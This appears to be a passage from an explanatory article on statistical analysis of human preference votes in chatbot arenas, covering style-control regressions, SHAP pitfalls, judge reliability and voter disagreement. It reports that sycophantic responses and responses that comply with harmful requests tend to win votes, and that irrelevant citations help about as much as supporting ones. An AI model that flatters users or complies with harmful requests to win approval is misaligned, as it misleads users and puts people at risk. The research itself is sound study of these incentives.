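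*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) examines experiments in which a language model plays a consumer choosing a flight, a hotel or a smartphone. It compares the Shapley values of individual words in the prompt with two simpler measures: the effect of a word on its own and the effect of leaving it out. For one model, the Shapley value had the same sign as the simpler measure for 65% to 78% of the words, depending on the product and the measure. Unrelated signs would agree about half the time. For a substantial minority of words, whether the word seemed to encourage or discourage a choice therefore depended on the attribution method. Some of the agreement figures are very uncertain, with one interval running from 18% to 76%.

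## What regression analyses of arena votes find

There are few studies like Li and colleagues' SHAP analysis of rationales, but researchers have analysed much larger collections of votes with logistic regression, usually interpreting the coefficients directly. A coefficient can be expressed as a change in odds, such as 11% higher odds of winning for each extra standard deviation of bold text. It also shows the direction of the effect, which a mean absolute SHAP value does not. Analysts can estimate a margin of error for each coefficient by resampling the votes, and can add a term for each AI model so that an attribute doesn't appear influential just because a popular model uses it a lot.

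### Style control

Chatbot Arena's operators popularised this kind of regression in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise. The group added response length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text) to the Bradley–Terry model, and the ranking changed. The formula for this method, known as style control, is

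$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \,\Delta_f\Bigr)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the AI models that wrote the two responses, $\Delta_f$ is the standardised difference between the responses on attribute $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that attribute's coefficient. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the sum into a probability.

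Each model's strength includes the effect of its typical style. If model X averages ten more bold phrases per answer than model Y, the gap between $\beta_X$ and $\beta_Y$ includes any advantage from that average difference. The coefficient for bold comes from variation around the average difference, such as whether X beats Y more often when it uses twenty more bold phrases than when both use the same number.

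Studies often report $e^{\gamma} - 1$, the proportional change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. A coefficient $\gamma$ of 0.174 means 19% higher odds, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 54.3%.

LMSYS overstated how well the method separates the effects of style and content. If better models also organise their answers better, adjusting for style removes some of their quality too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and has the same problem. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may go together with better answers.

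### 137,293 French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a preprint, contains the most detailed test of style control. It analyzes votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in October 2024 and that works much like Chatbot Arena. One of the three authors works for Compar:IA. After ties are dropped, 137,293 votes in French remain. The formatting analysis uses 137,113 of them, from battles between 116 models with at least 100 battles each.

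In 11% of the battles, the conversation continued after the vote, so Zilinskas and colleagues reconstructed the text on the screen when the person voted and measured only that. They counted the headers, list items, bold phrases, code blocks, emoji and tokens in each response. They also measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety.

The usual measure of word variety, the type–token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. A moving-average version, MATTR, averages the ratio over sliding windows of 50 tokens. In these votes, MATTR had almost no correlation with length (0.05).

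The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. Every column includes the terms for the AI models.

| Attribute | Fitted alone | With the other formatting attributes | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
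| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | – | – | +16.8% |
| Type–token ratio | – | – | −26.3% |

The estimate for bold falls by more than half from the first column to the last because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and to have headers and lists. Shapley values would have to divide this overlap among the attributes. A regression credits each attribute only with what the others cannot explain, so the estimates shrink as more attributes are added. The columns also differ in their data, because the joint model covers only the 127,092 battles with every measurement and caps extreme differences. With those changes, the first-column estimate for bold would be +20.4% instead of +19.0%.

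An analyst who measured only lists would report that they raise the odds of winning by 17%, but the joint model, which also includes other attributes, shows no clear association between lists and winning.

The type–token ratio has the largest coefficient in the joint model, but it is the least reliable. Long answers have low ratios and tend to win, so much of the −26.3% probably reflects length. The +8.3% for length therefore leaves out part of the advantage of longer answers. Length had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues first added it to the formatting attributes, but its coefficient shrank considerably once they added the language measures.

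MATTR held up better. Its 95% interval runs from +14.9% to +18.9%, and the estimate remained positive when Zilinskas and colleagues changed how they measured variety:

- a different index of variety, MTLD: +12.7%
- without common French function words: +11.7%
- without capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names: +13.3%

The result may reflect a preference for specificity rather than for rich vocabulary, because an answer full of specific technical terms also scores high on the vocabulary measure. The other language measures added little. Among those for readability and sentence structure, only the share of long sentences had a significant association that Zilinskas and colleagues were willing to interpret, at −3.6%.

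Limiting the data to battles in which the site chose both models at random made little difference to the estimates for bold (+12.4%) and MATTR (+16.0%), but lowered the estimate for length to +5.0%. The margins of error may still be too narrow, because the data doesn't identify users and a few frequent voters could account for many battles.

Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether formatting attributes change each other's effects, such as bold mattering more in an answer with headers. They added the product of every pair of formatting attributes to the regression. None of the ten products was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest effect, for headers with code blocks, was −7.1%, with an uncorrected interval from −13.1% to −0.4%. A test of all ten together was significant, but even tiny effects are significant with this many votes, and the extra terms didn't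 improve accuracy. The test could have missed a real interaction because some of the attributes are rare and overlap heavily.

Accuracy hardly changed in the other comparisons either. The regression predicted the winner in 63.5% of battles using formatting, 63.7% with length added and 64.2% with all the measures. Adding the full set of length and language measures produced about 900 more correct predictions in 127,000, on the same votes used to fit the regression. Part of the 63.5% comes from the strengths of the competing AI models, which every version of the regression includes.

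Leaving those model strengths out of the regression makes the coefficients much larger. Bold rises from +11.0% to +29.1%, MATTR from +16.8% to +32.3%, and average sentence length from +2.3% to +23.7%. Much of the raw association therefore comes from differences between models, which also differ in many other ways.

### Rankings and external benchmarks

Adjusting for formatting barely changes the Compar:IA ranking as a whole (the raw and adjusted ratings correlate at 0.985), but some models move a long way. Mistral-large-2512, whose responses are heavily formatted, falls from 3rd to 24th, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. With the joint adjustment, 36 of the 116 models move by ten ranks or more, and gpt-oss-120b drops 48 places.

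If presentation only misled voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to ability tests that involve no voters. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests and with LMArena's rankings. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Compared with | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Joint adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
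| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |
| LMArena, raw | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| LMArena, style-controlled | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven capability tests, and the joint adjustment lowered it with six. The samples are small and probably include many of the same models, so this consistency is weak evidence of a pattern. Every interval for the change in the first seven rows includes zero. The comparison neither supports nor rules out the idea that style control uncovers true ability.

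The most striking changes are on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable, but the main benchmark comparison can't test that impression because neither model has a matching entry in the Epoch index.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models whose answers contain more formatting tend to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). This would happen if formatting itself swayed voters, but also if stronger models organised their answers better. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems right, because the gap between the rankings shows how much a model's position depends on which explanation is correct.

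### Associations that change with context

A single coefficient per attribute can't show some large differences between single-question and longer conversations. Bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in votes cast after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds after a longer conversation. In the joint model, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association for MATTR changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

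Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that headings and bold text influence votes more when voters have little other information. After several turns, a voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This is plausible, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different tasks or reasons for voting.

Length had a larger effect when answers were short. A difference of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6% in battles with shorter answers, compared with 6.3% in battles with answers above the median length. Longer answers may already give voters enough detail, so additional length helps less. MATTR had a larger effect in battles with longer answers, raising the odds by 16.5%, compared with 4.5% in battles with shorter ones.

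The association between code blocks and votes also varied by type of request. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests, which helps explain why the overall figure was close to zero. Bold text had a positive association with winning for eight of the nine types of request, with translation the exception. These results are exploratory. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, and about a third of the prompts fit no category.

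### Finding attributes without a list

Style control, like earlier attribute studies, can only test attributes that somebody thought to measure. *DecipherPref* (2023) applied a Bradley–Terry model to human judgements released by OpenAI. It found that the qualities people favoured most varied by task, but that people consistently disliked outputs that were too brief, strayed off the subject or contained invented facts. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) compared the preferences of people and 32 language models. It found that people were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo, preferred responses that supported their own views, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits.

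Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the attributes. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract B's from A's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few active features. It has 32 features in total and uses about four per pair.
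3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask for a short description, such as "uses emojis".
4. Have another model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep the feature only if the two agree better than chance would allow.
5. Fit a logistic regression of the votes on one feature at a time, with the difference in word count as a control.

The first four steps find how the two responses in each pair differ, without using the votes. These differences determine which preferences the dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair took a secular view, for example, the votes couldn't show whether people prefer secular or traditional values. The last step uses the votes to find which preferences the annotators expressed.

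Two of the datasets show how much the choice of responses affects what the votes measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they answer at all. The responses in Community Alignment came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ in content, such as recommending luxury or budget travel.

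Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore can't confirm or contradict the high rank of correctness in the rationale study. The percentages in the table are differences in predicted win rate, in percentage points, between pairs in which A has more of the attribute and pairs in which B does.

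| Dataset | Attributes with a reliable description | Attributes that predict the choice | Largest positive estimate | Largest negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | Markdown formatting, +19% | Refuses the request, −31% |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Direct, practical suggestions, +36% | Prose instead of lists, −48% |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Neutral, non-profane tone, +14% | Uncertain or deflecting answer, −14% |
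| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Informative answer of several sentences, +44% | Answers only "yes", −32% |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Concise, direct advice, +31% | Brief reply without substance, −12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Long, reflective essay, +10% | Fulfils a harmful request, −34% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 19 | 15 | Coherent, fluent language, +43% | Short, minimal response, −34% |

Across the seven datasets, 98 of 160 attributes predicted the choice after correction for multiple tests. Directness and structured formatting predicted it in most datasets, but many other preferences conflict. Jokes and an informal tone make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Unlike the other datasets, Reddit's uses upvotes on forum users' comments as votes. A developer who trains one model on a mixture of these datasets would be training it on conflicting preferences.

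The +19% for markdown on LMArena and Compar:IA's smaller-looking figures for bold measure different things. A 19-point swing around an even contest, from 40.5% to 59.5%, more than doubles the odds, but it compares responses on opposite sides of a divide, while Compar:IA's figures compare responses one standard deviation apart. The LMArena regression also has no terms for the AI models, and Compar:IA's coefficient for bold more than doubled when Zilinskas and colleagues removed those terms.

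Fitting one attribute at a time also counts shared effects more than once. Refusals (−31%) and cautious, noncommittal framing (−21%) both count against a response on LMArena, and many responses probably have both. Each attribute's estimate then includes the full effect they share, as in the first column of the Compar:IA table.

The descriptions can also mislead. On Reddit, "concise, direct advice" is worth +31% and "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" +29%, but "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" is worth −10%. No simple preference about length or detail fits all three. Movva and colleagues treat a description as a starting point and advise reading the examples behind it.

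In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability lost heavily (−34%), although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left politically. Reading the examples changed the interpretation of this result, because the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response advised renting or thrift shopping. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but a model trained on these votes might learn to avoid sustainability even where it is relevant.

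The features also matched reasons that some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down for their choices. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for four inactive features.

Annotators also differ from one another. Overall, they preferred lists to prose by a wide margin, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose, so a single coefficient for the whole dataset is wrong for that group. Giving each annotator a separate coefficient for this one attribute slightly improved predictions of their other votes.

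### Relabelling the votes against refusals

The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Usually one response had declined a harmful or sexual request and the other had complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied.

They then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a reward model on both the original and the changed data. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error. Recalculating the LMArena ratings with the reversed votes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

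This is stronger evidence than a coefficient because Movva and colleagues changed the training data and measured the result. The experiment shows that this small group of votes made the reward model unsafe, so the feature had picked out the votes responsible. The experiment doesn't show how many votes a response would gain if someone replaced its refusal with an answer and changed nothing else.

### Citations in search answers

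Some attributes, such as citations, exist only on specialised arenas. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025 on models that search the web. They added citation attributes to the style-control regression. More citations were associated with more wins (a coefficient of 0.209), as were longer answers (0.334). The coefficient for length fell to 0.156 when the person only wanted to look up a fact.

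The type of source cited was weakly associated with votes. With the number of citations held constant, links to technical sites (0.073), community blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057) had positive coefficients, while links to Wikipedia had a negative one (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events. If so, voters were reacting to sources that fit the question poorly, much as the annotators reacted to poor fit with sustainability.

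The study's most worrying finding is that irrelevant citations appear to help a model win votes about as much as citations that support its claims. A language model checked the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.273.

The sample is small, though, and an answer with many citations will tend to have more of both the supporting and the irrelevant kind. The coefficient for irrelevant citations measures their separate effect only if the regression controls for the number of supporting ones. An experiment that swapped the links in otherwise identical answers would settle whether irrelevant citations themselves affect votes.

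### What a tree model with SHAP could add

A tree-based predictor with SHAP could discover patterns that an analyst would otherwise have to specify. The Compar:IA results suggest that such patterns exist: extra length helps short answers most, bold matters less after several turns, and code blocks suit coding requests. Pairs of formatting attributes, however, showed no clear interaction.

A tree model could find the last two patterns only if the table included the number of turns and the type of request. Once an analyst suspects such a pattern, they can model it in a regression by adding one term, such as the logarithm of length or a separate coefficient for longer conversations, and get an uncertainty interval for that term. A SHAP plot from a tree model might reveal the pattern sooner, so it is a good way to search for candidates, but regression is better for testing them.

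Results from Movva and colleagues suggest that how much a model can improve on plain logistic regression depends on the dataset. They trained a reward model that takes the full text as input and can use any interaction in it. On LMArena its AUC was 0.716, against 0.700 for a plain logistic regression on the 32 features, so a more flexible model of those features would probably do little better. On HH-RLHF the gap was much wider, 0.789 against 0.587. Some of that gap must reflect information the features lack. But interactions with the prompt also seem to matter on HH-RLHF, since letting the effect of a response's content depend on the prompt raised the AUC of a regression on the embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674.

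A linear model can explain a single vote without trees, because each attribute's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the two responses on that attribute. Suppose response A has two standard deviations more bold text than B and one standard deviation less vocabulary variety. With Compar:IA's joint coefficients, the extra bold text adds 2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.209 to A's log-odds of winning, and the lower variety subtracts 0.155. Together they raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 51.3%, before counting the strengths of the two AI models.

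A SHAP ranking of the same model would also be easy to misread. If the differences on each attribute have roughly similar distributions, the type–token ratio would have the longest bar, about twice that of MATTR, but the chart would not show that its coefficient is negative or that it probably stands in for length. Rare attributes would rank below common ones with the same standardised coefficients, because their average gap is smaller for the same standard deviation.

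Neither Zilinskas and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues compare their regressions with a tree model fitted to the same attributes. The measurements behind the Compar:IA study are public, so anyone can run that comparison. If trees predict held-out battles no better than a regression with terms for context and the logarithm of length, SHAP will not reveal any structure in those attributes that the regression misses.

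## How much of a vote the measured attributes can explain

SHAP values sum to the difference between the predictor's output and its average output, whether or not the predictor is accurate. Suppose an analyst replaces every vote with a coin toss and fits boosted trees to the results. The trees will fit chance patterns, SHAP will divide each prediction exactly among the attributes, and the bar chart will look as convincing as one from real votes. Only the accuracy on held-out votes, about 50%, will reveal the problem. Attributions therefore need to be reported with the predictor's held-out accuracy and some estimate of how high that accuracy could be.

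### HUMAINE and the 66% ceiling

Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, has tried many ways of raising this accuracy. In its HUMAINE project, members of the public in the UK and the US talk to two anonymous models at once. Prolific's post on the design, *HUMAINE*, explains that participants choose their own topic and take at least three turns before comparing the models on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust, ethics and safety. They then choose an overall winner. The June 2026 analysis covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, from a pool of 23,707 people.

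The researchers measured attributes such as length, structure, hedging and sycophancy, and added quality scores from an LLM judge. They predicted the winner either directly from these attributes or by first predicting the four separate judgements and then combining them. Accuracy reached about 66%, and further changes barely improved it.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tuning, calibration, or dropping the noisiest of the four judgements | Within half a point |
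| Sentence embeddings | About 59% accuracy |
| Testing on people who were not in the training data | No change |
| An LLM judge that reads both responses, also tried with the voter's past reasoning | About 1 point |
| Models that assume hidden groups of voters | No gain |
| Attributes proposed by a language model and scored blind | 1.4 points lower |

The 66% is the best accuracy these attempts achieved on these votes, and other data can be easier or harder to predict. Accuracy was much higher when one response was clearly better, but HUMAINE has few such cases by design. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) explain in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that it favours pairs of models whose winner is hardest to predict. The French regression reached a similar 64%, even with the strengths of the AI models included.

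The remaining 34%, which Prolific doesn't claim is noise, could come from unmeasured attributes, errors in the scores, differences between voters, or people who would vote differently on another day. Each of these affects an attribution differently.

### Why new attributes need blind scoring

A language model that is told which response won can nearly always give a reason for the win. If it also scores the responses, that information can bias the scores. For example, in 100 pairs whose responses commit equally to a recommendation, a judge that is told the winners might still score the winner as more committed in 30 pairs, the loser in 10, and the two as equal in 60. The attribute would then pick the winner in 75% of the 40 pairs where the scores differ, even though the scores reflect no difference in the text.

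Prolific tested whether a language model's explanations of people's choices were rationalisations. The model explained choices it was shown, and the researchers turned its explanations into attributes such as "cites named sources" and "commits to a recommendation". They then had the responses scored again without revealing the winners. Adding these blind scores lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so the explanations had been rationalisations. The same report still suggests that close votes depend on whether an answer fits the person's situation and commits to a recommendation, although both attributes were among those that failed the blind test.

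However, attributes derived from votes can succeed in predicting preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both answers, but only one drew on personal memories that the participant had supplied. A language model proposed criteria from labelled examples, and the researchers reduced these to about twelve. A logistic regression on these criteria predicted 72.8% of the votes of people whose data had not been used to derive the criteria or fit the weights. LLM judges predicted 58% to 60%.

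This figure is not directly comparable to HUMAINE's 66%, because the researchers selected pairs with large differences and kept only the 291 votes in which a person called one answer "much better".

### Attributes that nobody measured

The same study shows the effect of missing an important attribute. Three of its criteria concerned memory, including one on whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person. The others covered length, formatting and general quality.

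| Attributes in the predictor | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the answer without memory) | 55.0% |
| Memory only | 62.5% |
| Length, formatting and quality only | 67.0% |
| All | 72.8% |

A SHAP chart without the memory attributes would not have shown that anything was missing. The four accuracies also give Shapley values for the two groups. The memory group adds 7.5 points if it comes first and 5.8 if it comes second, so its share is the average of the two, 6.65 points. The other group's share is 11.15 points, which makes up the rest of the 17.8-point improvement over the simple rule. With 291 votes, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so the split is approximate.

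An analyst who suspects that the list omits an attribute can compare the predictor with a model trained on the full text, as Movva and colleagues did. Across five datasets, the average AUC was 0.672 for their features and 0.766 for the full text. Even a small gap does not prove that the list is complete, because the text doesn't include what only the voter knows, such as which answer suited their circumstances.

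### Substance, sycophancy and verbosity

Prolific also used 49,383 votes to estimate how strongly individual attributes predict votes. The table gives the odds ratio for a difference of one standard deviation in an attribute between the two responses. The within-model column comes from a regression that also includes the strength of each AI model.

| Attribute | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio |
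|---|---|---|
| Substance (whether the response achieved the person's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When two responses are otherwise evenly matched, the within-model figures give the more substantial one a 56% chance of winning, the more sycophantic one 53% and the more verbose one 49%. In log-odds, the effect of substance is 1.4 times that of sycophancy in the pooled column and 2.2 times in the within-model column. A SHAP chart of the pooled model would therefore make sycophancy look more important, relative to substance, than a chart of the within-model one would.

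These figures come from a company's own report, which was not peer reviewed, and a language model scored the attributes. Since Prolific doesn't release the conversations, outsiders can't rescore them. The substance score may also be partly circular. Petrova and colleagues published the scoring prompt for an earlier release, and it defines the lowest score for goal achievement partly by whether the user says the model failed. If the 2026 scores used a similar prompt, they include some of the voter's own reaction, which predicts the vote. In that earlier release, 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5 out of 5, so the scores do little to distinguish between two good responses.

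Only about 15% of winners were the wordier response, yet an odds ratio near 1 means that wordier responses won almost as often as they lost. This could happen if the two responses had equal verbosity scores in most comparisons. In the French study, which counted tokens, extra length was associated with 8% higher odds of winning. The results could differ because token counts detect smaller differences in length, or because HUMAINE's conversations were longer.

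### The halo effect

People who like a response overall tend to rate it highly on everything, a bias known as the halo effect. Someone who prefers response A for its friendly tone may also rate its reasoning and trustworthiness higher. If an analyst uses those ratings as attributes, the predictor will be accurate, but SHAP will spread the credit over tone, reasoning and trust, even though only tone influenced the choice.

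HUMAINE's ratings overlap in this way. In a pilot study, 514 people rated conversations on 30 scales. When Petrova and colleagues tried to separate task effectiveness from reasoning, they estimated a correlation of 1.006 between the two. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings did not distinguish them. In the 2026 data, a single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five judgements.

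Besides the halo effect, another possible cause is that a model that reasons well does complete more tasks. In about 17% of decisive votes, at least one of the four judgements went against the overall winner, so voters don't always let one impression decide everything.

Prolific suggests that the match between this 65% and the predictor's 66% accuracy is probably no coincidence. If a rating is mostly one overall judgement, it argues, that judgement's share of the variance limits how well a predictor can do. But the two percentages measure different things. If $k$ ratings all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, their main component explains this share of the variance:

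$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

For five ratings, a share of 65% requires a correlation of about 0.56. With three questions and the same correlation, the share would be 71%, but the votes would be no easier to predict. The two scales also have different baselines, since guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and five unrelated ratings give a share of 20%. If each participant gave the same answer to all five questions, the share would be 100%, even if that answer were hard to predict from the conversation.

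LLM judges show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, measured the correlation between scores on different traits after controlling for essay quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The audit could not establish whether the effect is weaker or stronger in people, because the same human raters' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration method and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another. To limit the problem, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge assess one criterion at a time. In the rationale study, Li and colleagues asked for all twelve scores at once.

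### How scoring error moves credit

Random errors in the scores can also shift credit from one attribute to another. Suppose that the margin by which a voter prefers A equals the true difference in correctness, so completeness has no effect. The true differences in correctness and completeness each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The judge scores completeness perfectly, but its correctness scores have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of their variance is error, so their total variance is 2.

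A linear regression of the margin on the two scores solves these equations, with $w_C$ for the weight of correctness and $w_K$ for completeness:

$$2w_C + 0.6w_K = 1$$

$$0.6w_C + w_K = 0.6$$

The solution is $w_C = 0.64/1.64 \approx 0.39$ and $w_K = 0.60/1.64 \approx 0.37$. Completeness gets almost the same weight as correctness because it contains information about true correctness that the noisy score lacks. Including completeness improves the regression's predictions, but a reader would wrongly conclude from its weight that voters care about completeness.

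The mean absolute SHAP value also depends on the spread of each score. The table assumes normally distributed scores and the marginal version of SHAP.

| Reliability of the correctness scores | Weight of correctness | Weight of completeness | Completeness's share of total mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 55% |

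At a reliability of 0.3, the attribute with no effect ranks first. Collecting more votes would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of the same wrong weights. The errors also lower accuracy: at a reliability of 0.5, the predictor picks the winner about 79% of the time, even though the voter in this example always votes by correctness.

An analyst who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Here the error variance is 1, and subtracting it from the 2 in the first equation recovers the true weights of 1 and 0. Estimating that variance requires repeated scores of the same responses, preferably some of them by people.

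### How reliable attribute scores are

Some of the error is randomness in the judge's output. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the output more random, had a kappa of only 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Averaging many runs removes this error but not a judge's consistent mistakes, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) assesses a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

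Averaging different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, averaging two judges of reliability 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging four gives 0.8. But LLM judges may share errors. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed exactly on 82% of verdicts about research ideas. Each agreed with people in 64% to 65% of cases, and people agreed with one another in 44%. Most of the disagreements involved a tie instead of opposite choices. The two models may agree this often because both judge quality well, or because they share habits that people lack.

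Reliability also differs between attributes. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human annotators agreed most about completeness and least about whether an answer stayed within its scope. With scores like these, some of the credit for staying within scope could go to completeness, as some of the credit for correctness did in the example.

A published reliability figure may not carry over to a new set of votes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such a figure depends on how much the scored responses vary, so it doesn't describe the judge alone. This matters a great deal for attribute differences, because two responses to one prompt are often similar. If single scores have reliability $\rho$, the scores of the two responses have correlation $r$, and the errors are independent, the reliability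 of the difference is

$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

A judge with a reliability of 0.8 produces differences with a reliability of only 0.5 when $r$ is 0.6. Arenas that pair similar models therefore make correctness harder to detect, both by shrinking the true gaps and by making the measured gaps less reliable.

### How often people repeat their own votes

No predictor can reliably predict votes that people would not repeat. To estimate how many such votes there are, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge 75 of their comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

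| Original vote | Chose the same response again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The highest possible accuracy can be higher than these percentages. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability $q$ each time. Two independent votes agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a perfect predictor is right with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.8 in every comparison, the votes agree 68% of the time and the highest possible accuracy is 80%. If people are certain about 36% of comparisons and toss a coin for the rest, the votes also agree 68% of the time, but the highest possible accuracy is only 68%. So when repeat votes agree 68% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

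The study describes its predictor's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement for strong preferences. By the same reasoning, the limit on accuracy for those votes could be as high as 85%, so much may remain unexplained. The sample is also very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the interval for overall agreement would run from about 57% to 79%.

Prolific has not yet run its planned repeat study. If its voters are about as consistent, a predictor that is right 66% of the time could be close to the highest possible accuracy or 14 points below it.

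### When voters disagree

An attribution computed from pooled votes may not describe any individual voter. Suppose half the voters like long answers and half dislike them, with weights of +0.8 and −0.8 for the same difference in length. The pooled predictor gives length a weight of zero, so the SHAP values for length are also zero, even though length matters to every voter. When one answer is longer by that amount, separate predictors for the two groups would be right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the pooled predictor.

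Real disagreements are usually less evenly split, like the one over prose and lists in the Community Alignment data. Movva and colleagues found that the coefficient for prose had a standard deviation of 0.42 across people, compared with at most 0.22 for any other attribute. Even so, fitting this coefficient separately for each person raised AUC by at most 1.1 points.

In HUMAINE, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. Yet in the earlier release, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. These results are compatible because a small shift in each person's votes can reorder models that are nearly equal.

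Prolific found a stronger pattern in how people combine their judgements. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the judgements favoured the same model. In another 41%, the choice depended on some of the four judgements and the others were ties. Participants repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. But the researchers work out the pattern from the ratings, so they can't use it to predict a vote before the person casts it.

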